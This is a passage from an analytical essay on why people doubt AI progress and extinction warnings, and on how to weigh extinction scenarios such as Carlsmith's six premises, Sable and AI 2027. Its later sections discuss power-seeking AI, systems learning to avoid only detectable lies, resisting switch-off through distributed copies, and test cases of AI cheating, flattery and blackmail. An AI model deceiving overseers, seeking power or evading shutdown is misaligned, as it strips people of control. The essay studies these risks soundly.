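Turing had suggested a mechanism, writing that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. A chess program looks brilliant until someone explains that it searches through millions of positions. Turing therefore expected experts to explain machine intelligence away, which was one reason to have ordinary people as judges in his imitation game. Ordinary people are prone to the opposite mistake, the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple chatbot of the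 1960s that many users credited with understanding them.

If the AI effect sustains doubt, doubters should value an ability less once machines acquire it. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes an experiment that came close to testing this. Santoro and Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of these to some extent, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human, and a survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 people then read an article about either AI or trees and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. The psychologists had also expected this group to give lower ratings to the attributes shared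 with AI, but it did not.

The participants placed more value on what machines lack, but they didn't dismiss what machines have mastered, which is the response that would protect a doubter from new evidence. They were also judging what matters in a human being, not what counts as intelligence or what machines will be able to do. Someone who reads about AI and decides that love matters more than logic could still expect machines to surpass everybody at logic. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to set humans apart, which can't be determined from a single reading session.

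Changing a test after a machine has passed it can be sensible. Multiplying six-digit numbers mentally is a useful sign of general ability in children, because a child who can do it is probably good at other kinds of mathematics too. A pocket calculator can multiply without being good at other kinds of mathematics, so the same test doesn't show general ability in a machine. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* describes a similar case in chess. AI researchers had argued that any program able to play such a complex game would have to rely on techniques useful for real-world problems, but this turned out to be wrong.

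*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two interpretations of this history. People may be changing the standard for intelligence to exclude machines, or they may be learning what intelligence is. One could test this by asking doubters in advance what result would change their minds. There is reason to suspect the first if they can't name any, or if most people would fail their new standard.

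Bregman accuses sceptics of repeatedly moving the goalposts. In his account, they first called AI a spicy autocomplete, then conceded that it could mimic but said it would never reason. When it passed the tests, they said that no serious business was using it, and when businesses did, they called it a financial bubble. He doesn't show that the same people said all of these things. If one critic said in 2021 that models would never reason, and another said in 2026 that AI companies are overvalued, neither has moved the goalposts. The bubble claim is about finance, not what AI can do, as Bregman partly recognises when he points out that railways outlived the railway bubbles.

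### Growth that doubles

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose that an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that four months ago it could manage only half an hour. If the length keeps doubling every four months, then after *t* months it will be

2^(t/4) hours,

which comes to 512 hours after three years, or nearly thirteen working weeks. Someone who extends the same two points in a straight line adds half an hour every four months and expects five and a half hours. Both people have seen the same evidence, but the second will find talk of AI doing months of work absurd.

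Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give this bias as one reason why warnings about AI have not mobilised the public. They cite a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria that demonstrated the bias, and work by Schonger and Sele (2021) which indicates that even highly educated people who know about the bias have it. Neither study was about AI. If the bias does affect beliefs about AI, it should mainly sustain doubt that advanced AI is coming soon, because it gives people no reason to think that machines can never match the mind.

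Forecasters have often underestimated AI, which fits this explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which they predicted that the best score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, would rise from 44% to 57.1%. It rose to 67.5%. In a follow-up contest for 2023, their forecasts were too low again, and AI experts were even further off. But a score capped at 100% can't keep doubling, so failure to grasp exponential growth is at best part of the reason. Progress on some tests has also been uneven. On ARC, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 model partly overcame the test later that year. Even someone who understood exponential growth could not have predicted that jump from the earlier scores.

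A doubter may also understand exponential growth but deny that AI is growing that way. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's record of task lengths doesn't support exponential growth, even over short periods. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off, and found that the inflection point had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own.

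Their curve has fit poorly since they published it in February 2026, because task lengths kept growing fast, although METR has had trouble measuring the longest ones. They are still right that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and that nothing in the real world doubles forever. Anyone who attributes a doubter's views to exponential growth bias should first check that the doubter got the arithmetic wrong.

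### Thoughts of death and other unwelcome conclusions

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame the fear of death, relying on terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s in psychology. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing view of the world. If so, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get people's attention and then cause most of them to dismiss it.

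The support for this comes from research on other subjects, including cancer care and advertising, and one of the theory's classic findings failed to replicate. In the original experiment, from the 1990s, writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. More than a dozen laboratories repeated the experiment in a project called Many Labs 4 and did not find the effect, even when they followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. The result makes the theory a weak foundation for advice about AI, though the project tested only one effect and doesn't show that people are happy to think about death.

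Even if the theory is true, it doesn't clearly predict doubt about AI. According to the theory, thoughts of death strengthen whatever outlook a person already has, so someone who has always thought that technology would ruin us should become *more* willing to believe the warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction. This is hard to believe, since most Americans readily told pollsters in September 2026 that AI might threaten human survival. In the poll that Jain reported, most voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top issues. Avoidance would explain this better than incapacity, since people can agree about the risk when asked and otherwise prefer not to think about it. People who feel helpless would also produce this pattern.

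Trippenbach and colleagues mention an apparent counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was as much about mass death as any warning about AI, but it influenced opinion and policy. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of their own cities. If that is the reason, unfamiliarity is a bigger obstacle for AI warnings than the subject of death. They list unfamiliarity as a separate barrier, citing research that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and hardly anyone has memories related to a machine takeover except from films.

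In his 1950 paper, Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom say this openly, but he thought it influenced most who consider the matter at all. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He did not think the argument needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

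Turing offered no evidence, and no experiment described here has tested his idea on doubters. If he was right, people should find the same test result more convincing when they expect it to have good consequences than when they expect bad ones. Academics and writers should also doubt more than people who take pride in something other than their intellect. That comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because academics have also read more of the arguments against AI.

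Wishful thinking can also lead people to believe that advanced AI is possible. An engineer who has spent ten years and most of his savings on AI might be very reluctant to accept that his methods are a dead end.

### Party loyalty and the word "denial"

Bregman argues that people on the left now treat AI as many on the right treated climate change. He mentions the "stochastic parrots" paper and Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 described ChatGPT as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". To a progressive who distrusts technology companies, "AI is powerful" can sound like their advertising, and saying it may feel like changing sides. Doubting chatbots carries no social risk among friends who all mock them.

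Dislike of AI could have a similar effect even without politics. People who hate something often assume it is bad in every way, so those who think AI is ruining their profession may also decide that it doesn't work, although AI would have to work fairly well to ruin a profession. Dislike may also limit what people see. If customers resent talking to machines, businesses have a reason to keep machines away from them, and the few that customers do encounter may be the cheapest available.

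If loyalty explains the doubt, beliefs about AI should differ between political camps, and people should change their minds when their own side does. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters in Politico's September poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Pausing AI development was favoured by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. If denial is a habit of the left, it does not appear among the left's voters as indifference to the danger. Bregman could reply that he meant journalists and academics, and that people can fear AI while thinking it stupid. The poll cannot settle either point, since it covered the general public and did not measure how capable people think AI is.

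Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, explains the doubt differently. In his article *The rise of AI denialism*, he wrote that society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He saw signs of this in claims that chatbots produce only "AI slop", that progress has stalled and that the boom is just another bubble.

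In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, Richard Stevens objects that Rosenberg changed the meaning of his central word. "Denialism" means rejecting established facts despite strong evidence, whereas "denial" is an ordinary reaction to something painful, and a person can disagree with Rosenberg without doing either. Stevens also complains that Rosenberg doesn't say who made the sceptical claims. He calls the tactic "poisoning the well" because it turns readers against critics before anyone has answered their arguments. But he accepts that the label would fit someone who claimed that AI systems never improve.

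Stevens is right that explaining why someone believes a thing does not show that the belief is false. One could diagnose anyone in this debate the same way. Rosenberg sells AI, and Mind Matters belongs to an institute committed to "human exceptionalism", so both have motives for their conclusions, but we can't tell from their motives who is right. Looking for a psychological cause makes sense once a claim has failed on the evidence. It is reasonable to look for one behind the claim that progress has stopped, but not behind the claim that AI companies are overvalued.

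Experts also agree less about AI than the comparison with climate change requires. A doubter who expects scaled-up versions of current systems to fall short of AGI agrees with most of the specialists who answered AAAI's question about it.

Bregman calls the refusal to engage with AI "the left's version of climate denial", and he applies this label both to people who think AI is a silly parrot and to people who think it is too dangerous for anyone to build. He also opposes a moratorium on AI, which he thinks would only move the data centres to other countries. An advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence should probably be cautious about quoting him against sceptics.

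### Reasons to distrust the messengers

Much of what the public hears about the power of AI comes from people who profit from it. Landymore reports that 26% of Politico's respondents dismissed AI leaders' warnings of extinction as a marketing stunt. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot.

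In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, explains how a warning can work as an advertisement. He observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering trillion-dollar stock market launches and need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history. A machine that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also handle routine tasks such as email. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio does not accuse him of lying, but thinks a sincere warning can still help to sell the product.

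*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to test scores. It recommends scepticism towards claims that AI reasons almost like a human, because those who profit most from such claims also claim to know the research best. It also criticises many prominent tests for misleading the public about how human-like AI has become. This is a good reason to prefer tests run by outsiders, but a much weaker reason to ignore all tests.

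People who remember earlier promises have a further reason for doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that old predictions tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were made, though the data are limited. If experts said "in about twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2000, hearing it once more tells us very little. Serazio similarly notes that the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development used language much like that of the latest warnings. But the letter spoke of "profound risks" and did not predict a catastrophe by 2026, so its warning has not failed the way a prediction does when its date passes.

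Probability theory shows how reasonable people can react differently to the same announcement. Nora and Karl both think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is imminent. Then several AI companies announce that it is.

Nora thinks the companies would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, which tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, her new probability is

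(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

Karl thinks the companies would say it with probability 0.95 either way, because it attracts investors. His new probability is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 20%.

Karl hasn't changed his mind, and he has made no mistake. He and Nora agreed about AI before the announcement and disagree only about companies. Repeating the announcement more loudly won't persuade him. He can doubt it without thinking that anyone is lying, because a company full of sincere enthusiasts might make the announcement just as readily if it were false.

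Other evidence could move Karl a great deal. Suppose an independent laboratory with nothing to sell reports signs that superintelligence is close. Karl thinks it would report this with probability 0.8 if superintelligence were close and 0.2 if it were not, so the report should raise his estimate that it is close from 20% to 50%. If he stays at 20% and discovers a new reason to distrust the laboratory, his distrust begins to look like an excuse. It would also look like one if he dismissed a company's warnings as self-interested but believed its assurances that its products are safe.

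The example doesn't establish whether Karl's 0.95 is right. Companies in most industries don't advertise that their product might kill customers, so he may be overestimating how readily they would do so falsely. But Elon Musk's failed prediction of superhuman AI by the end of 2025 shows that false announcements do occur.

People can distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. Some of them may be worried because they don't trust the people in charge.

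### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers have directly tested few of these explanations on beliefs about AI, and several predict the same behaviour. For example, a doubter who dismisses a company's test result could be protecting a worldview or sensibly treating the result as a sales pitch.

A researcher could recruit people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive within, say, ten years, and show them all the same real result, such as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026. The researcher would vary, across groups, who reports the result and whether the text then describes cures for diseases or human extinction. Some participants would also see a table of past doublings in task length, and some would say beforehand which achievements would impress them.

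| Explanation | Evidence from beliefs about AI so far | What the study should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| People have not seen the results | Bregman's impression | Every version changes many minds |
| Shifting standard | An experiment on what is essential to being human, with mixed results | People stop being impressed by an achievement they had named once they learn that AI has managed it |
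| Exponential growth bias | None direct; borrowed from other subjects | The table of doublings brings forecast dates forward |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | None direct; borrowed, and a classic experiment failed to replicate | People doubt the result more after reading about extinction than after reading about an equally bad future without deaths |
| Unwelcome conclusion | None; Turing's guess | People doubt the result more before any bad future than before a good one |
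| Group loyalty | Polls by party, which fit poorly | A speaker from the person's own side changes minds, even one with money in AI |
| Distrust of interested sources | Polls that measure distrust but not its effect on belief | A speaker with nothing to gain changes minds, whatever their politics |

To separate fear of death from dislike of bad news, the study would need a third ending, in which everyone survives but machines run everything. Loyalty and distrust are harder to tell apart, because most people trust their own side more. Researchers would need speakers from both political camps, some with shares in an AI company and some without, and would have to tell participants which speakers own shares.

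The questions should be about what machines will do, such as whether an AI will run a profitable company without human help by 2030. Asking whether AI is "really intelligent" would let people accept every fact and keep their answer by redefining the word. Paying people for accurate forecasts would also help, since someone who mocks chatbots to please friends might still bet on them in private. The researcher should question the same people again some months later, after newer models have come out, because some who changed their minds in the experiment may have changed them back, and others who were unmoved may have since tried a better chatbot.

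## Picking at the details of an extinction scenario

People who accept that superintelligence is possible, or grant it for the sake of argument, often ask how it could kill everyone. Advocates usually answer with an extinction scenario, and the listener looks for a step that couldn't happen. Suppose an advocate describes an AI that takes control of automated factories, and her listener works in one. He tells her that the machines jam twice a week and that the factory would stop within days without a mechanic. She has no answer, and he concludes that AI isn't going to end humanity.

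He may be right about factories. But she claimed that a superintelligence could find *some* way to defeat humanity, and he has ruled out only one. If she offers another, he may find a flaw in that too, and by the fourth example he will suspect her of making them up.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues both sides of such an exchange. He tells a short story in which a cult asks a superintelligent AI to help it destroy humanity, then objects that developers will make the AI refuse, that the weapon may be physically impossible, that the information is already public, and that hardly anybody wants the world to end. He answers each objection, but says he wants to show how such arguments go, not to convince anyone. The objection he considers strongest is that humanity will meet smaller problems first and deal with them, as it did with the hole in the ozone layer. This objection applies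 to almost any extinction scenario, not just one involving a particular weapon. Nielsen replies that institutions may not have time to adapt, because even experts can fail to foresee a sudden advance. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also thinks that many people find a rogue AI implausible, so they dismiss the whole danger, including the risk that people would use superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. Like the factory worker, they reject a conclusion because they reject one way of reaching it.

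### The advocate's dilemma

An advocate who refuses to give an example sounds as if she doesn't have one. If she does give one, it will probably include something that her listener knows more about than she does, and he needs to find only one mistake to reject the whole example.

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have attacked it from both sides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that its theoretical arguments are vague. They also object that one of its three parts consists entirely of a story about a fictional AI called Sable. (The three critics run an AI company, so they have an interest in the book being wrong.)

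In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) tries to avoid the problem by listing kinds of resources an AI might seek, such as money, computing power and influence over people, instead of telling a story. He calls these illustrations and admits that they sound like science fiction. He also describes what could hold an AI back in each case, since getting power is much harder than wanting it. A list like this gives critics less to refute, but it is also less likely to make a reader feel that the danger is real.

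### Chains and routes

How much a refuted step should matter depends on how the argument fits together. In a chain, every step has to happen. If a scenario has six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%.

If the listener shows that any one of the six steps is impossible, the chance drops to zero.

Now suppose that there are ten separate routes to the same outcome, each with only a 3% chance, and that they are independent, which means that the success or failure of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

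1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

If the listener refutes one route completely, nine remain, and the chance is still about 24%.

A **load-bearing detail** is a step that an argument's conclusion depends on. Other details are illustrations, which an advocate can replace. The factories were load-bearing in the advocate's story, which could not happen without them, but she could have replaced them in her argument.

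Advocates often say that their argument includes several possible routes to extinction. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that AI would have over human scientists, such as speed, and claims that many of them would each be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly. Soares goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022). He thinks that most possible futures end in ruin, and he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

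But independence is a strong assumption. Every route in these arguments begins with a very capable AI whose aims conflict with ours. Suppose that the chance of such an AI is 20%, and that each of the ten routes would then have a 15% chance of working. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. But the chance that at least one works is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 16%.

Refuting one route to extinction lowers the advocate's estimate of the risk to about 15%. Persuading the advocate that the chance of such an AI is 10% instead of 20% would lower the estimate to 8%, and showing that nobody will ever build one would lower it to zero. A critic should therefore focus mostly on what the routes have in common.

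The factory worker's objection may also apply to more routes than the advocate thinks. If machines need constant human maintenance, that counts against every route in which machines replace people. Before she says there are plenty of other ways, she should check whether the same objection rules them out. A long list can also exaggerate a danger. Fifty far-fetched but independent routes at 1% each give a combined chance of nearly 40%, and it is hard to tell whether a far-fetched route has a 1% chance or a thousandth of that.

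### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to write the argument as a chain. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
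| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build AI that has this fault but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in this way and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

An existential catastrophe, roughly, destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth, even if people survive. Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so he didn't put much weight on the exact figure.

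Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't reason like this at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with an example from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded he had at most a 2% chance of being the nominee. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

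A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than Silver had thought, so his chances in the fifth should rise. People who estimate all the stages in advance tend not to raise the later probabilities enough. They also overlook ways of reaching the end without passing every stage. Most people avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. Someone who gives every stage a 50% chance will give a three-stage event a 12.5% chance and a six-stage event less than 2%.

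Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his estimate on another subject an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman agreed that each probability must assume that the earlier stages have happened, and said that his did. Businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete every step to a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the final figure. It also protects against excessive optimism about plans by making people think about what has to go right.

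Soares accused Carlsmith of the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The number of premises can't explain this gap, because both used three. Soares could still argue that thinking in stages had made Carlsmith's numbers too moderate. The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions isn't evidence against that, because he deliberately made them agree.

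Carlsmith replied that some claims do depend on several things all being true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides, and he doubts that three premises can be too many when the conclusion requires both that AI arrives and that we fail to control it.

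Soares wanted people to treat survival as a chain of necessary steps too. If humanity needs three things to go right, and each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones did, the chance of survival is 12.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. The real disagreement seems to be about which steps are necessary. Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate, but it gives the right answer only if every step is necessary, and critics should check this for lists of things that must go right as well as lists of things that must go wrong.

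### "It has no body" and "We could switch it off"

To test whether an objection undermines the advocates' argument, one can assume it is correct and check whether any of their four premises would then be false. This test gives different results for the two most familiar objections.

**"It has no body."** None of the four premises mentions a body. The fourth, that humans could not stop a superintelligence with unintended aims, would be doubtful if software could affect nothing beyond a screen. But company heads get products made mostly by instructing and paying other people, and Carlsmith points out that an AI might likewise get people to work for it. The objection in its usual form therefore doesn't undermine any of the premises.

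A better version of the objection is that an AI would need time and human help. Carlsmith accepts that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which would slow down even a brilliant planner. An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep its power stations running. As long as machines can't maintain themselves, this is a serious objection to any scenario of sudden extinction. It is a weaker objection to permanent loss of control, because an AI in control could keep people alive to do the work.

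**"We could switch it off."** If people could always do this in time, the fourth premise would be false, but whether they could is disputed. They would have to notice that something was wrong, and Carlsmith warns that a system trained not to lie might learn only to avoid lies that people can detect. They would also have to agree to act, although hospitals and banks might depend on the system by then and a rival country might keep its own running. Finally, the switch would have to work, which is easy to arrange for a single machine in a laboratory but much harder for a system with copies in many places.

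None of this shows that people would fail. Carlsmith gives his fifth premise a 40% chance, which implies a 60% chance that humanity would keep or regain control even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks frightening accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. An advocate who mocks the idea of an off switch is therefore dismissing one of the main reasons for hope in the best-known estimate from her own side.

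If a listener doubts one technology in an extinction scenario, another can usually take its place, but this is harder when the objection rules out a whole class of technologies. Carlsmith told Soares that stories of an AI takeover get harder to tell without speculative technologies. Soares thought that any one of several such technologies would be enough. A listener who shows that all of them are decades away has therefore ruled out many routes to a takeover.

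Academic critics tend to challenge the premises of the argument for AI risk. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the case that advanced AI would seek power, might get it and could cause a catastrophe as a result. Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power, using theorems about what agents with many different goals would do. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such theorems. If he is right, the power-seeking premise loses some of its support, and improving the details of an extinction scenario, such as its account of factories, would not restore it. The premise could still be true, because there are other arguments for it.

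### Sable and *AI 2027*

Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as one illustration of how a superintelligence might win. They compare the situation to a chess game between a beginner and a champion, where anyone can predict the winner without being able to predict the champion's moves. If the comparison holds, any event in the story could be replaced with another without changing the outcome.

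Barnett and colleagues hardly mention the scenario's events and mostly dispute the claim that training gives AI strange aims. The book's online appendix cites bad behaviour by real AI systems, including cheating, flattery and blackmail in a test, as evidence of "alien drives". The critics reply that humans do all of these things. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but a superintelligence with the aims of an ambitious human could also be dangerous.

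Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that engineers will get only one try. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers must solve the problem while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the solution must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can find and fix problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

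Even with gradual progress, some system would be the first that could win, but its makers would have had practice with systems nearly as strong. The crux is whether what they learned would apply to that first system, and Carlsmith gives a reason to worry that it might not. More capable systems are better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remained. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also criticises what the book's argument depends on, so these critics are disputing more than details.

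*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, offers many more details to pick at. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. A story with so many events is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Even if it had only twenty steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, it would have about a 12% chance of coming true in full, the same as six steps at 70%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew this and offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

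The date in the title of AI 2027 is the detail easiest to attack. It was close to the authors' most likely year, but their middle estimates were later, and by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind the date. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a period ten times as long as the first one takes, so the projected task length shoots up within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted some of the criticisms.

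The critique damages the forecast, and anyone who wanted governments to act because superintelligence would arrive in 2027 should take it seriously. It doesn't affect the four premises, because none of them specifies a date. Still, the year is in the title, so readers can reasonably treat it as important.

A detail that could be replaced without weakening the argument that AI is dangerous can still be essential to the argument for a particular policy. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes this point against people who welcome anything that draws attention to the danger. Slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for quite different research and laws. In an example from *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), fear of misuse is a reason to restrict the best AI to governments and trusted groups, while fear that a few people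 will gain too much power is a reason to spread it widely. Advocates can't choose between these policies without considering how the disaster would happen.

### When it is fair to demand a mechanism

The factory worker was right to ask how AI could kill everyone. Many predicted disasters never happen, and asking for the steps is one way to find the weak predictions. The chess comparison doesn't excuse advocates from answering. We trust the champion to beat a beginner because champions have done so many times and we know the rules allow it. No superintelligence has ever played against humanity, and people disagree about whether the "rules" allow it to win.

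A failed example should therefore lower a listener's confidence, though usually not to zero. Suppose that he thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He expects an advocate to produce a convincing example with probability 0.6 if this is true and 0.2 if it is false, since a good storyteller can make false things convincing. If she fails, his new probability should be

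(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

A second failure would lower the figure to 20% if it were as informative as the first. It is probably less informative, because it comes from the same advocate, who may just be bad at coming up with examples.

She can't reply that failed examples never count, because then successful ones couldn't count either, and she would have no reason to tell stories. To that extent, Barnett and colleagues are right to call the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real aims, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is partly unfair, because nobody trained the colleague until she brought cookies, and we know a lot about what people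 are like. But if friendly behaviour counts for almost nothing, believers in the theory should say which behaviour of present systems would count against it.

Sceptics should accept a similar duty. A listener who asks for a mechanism is not testing the conclusion either if no number of good examples would change his mind.

### What psychology suggests

Research on stories suggests that details should help the advocate. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In one experiment, 115 professional forecasters made estimates for the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and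 that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed over three times as likely.

In another experiment, 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky used this case to explain the fallacy in *Burdensome Details*, long before he helped write the story of Sable. Training in statistics made little difference in the original research, according to The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*. The effect shrinks when researchers ask how many people out of a hundred fit each description. Some critics think participants read "supports unwed mothers" as "supports unwed mothers and doesn't cut funds", which would make their answers less foolish.

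If this research applies to AI, people who have no strong objection to a detailed extinction scenario will think it likelier than they should. A listener who examines each step would then be correcting that error, but he would make a different one if he concluded that refuting the scenario also refutes the broader claim that AI could cause extinction.

*Disconfirmation bias*, the tendency to examine unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, may explain why some listeners look for holes in an extinction scenario. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, and gave them two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. For some students the first study gave evidence for the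 death penalty and the second gave evidence against it, and for the others the results were swapped. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better done and found faults in the other. They also said that reading the studies had strengthened their views.

Kari Edwards and Edward Smith (1996) had students judge short arguments on several controversial issues. The students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and rated them weaker. They also listed more thoughts about these arguments, mostly attempts to refute them. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found much the same bias in two experiments with about 260 students, who read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The bias was greatest in those with strong views and a good knowledge of politics.

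People do seem to judge unwelcome arguments more harshly, but later studies make it doubtful that hearing such arguments usually makes them more stubborn. Taber and two other colleagues found the bias again in 2009, using eight issues, and also found that people's views became more extreme. But a 1993 study by Arthur Miller and colleagues on the death penalty found that people said their views had hardened, while ratings taken before and after did not show it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments, one modelled on the 1979 study, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushes people further away.

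Some of this harshness is sensible. Anyone with good evidence for a belief should expect an argument against it to contain a mistake, and can reasonably look for one. The studies also concern subjects on which people already had firm opinions. Many people have no settled view on whether AI could end humanity, so the bias should be weaker in them than in committed sceptics. It should be as strong in committed advocates reading a critic like Thorstad as it is in those sceptics.

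There is very little direct evidence that the public defends itself against warnings about AI by picking at details. No published experiment seems to have shown people an extinction scenario, refuted one step and then measured whether they still believed the broader claim. The dissenters in the Rethink Priorities survey who said that AI has no body or that people could turn it off had read a single sentence about extinction, not a scenario, so they can't have been reacting to a weak step in one. The remaining evidence is mostly advocates' memories of their own conversations. People remember arguments that they lost unfairly, and an advocate may never learn that a listener who refuted one detail kept thinking about the warning afterward.

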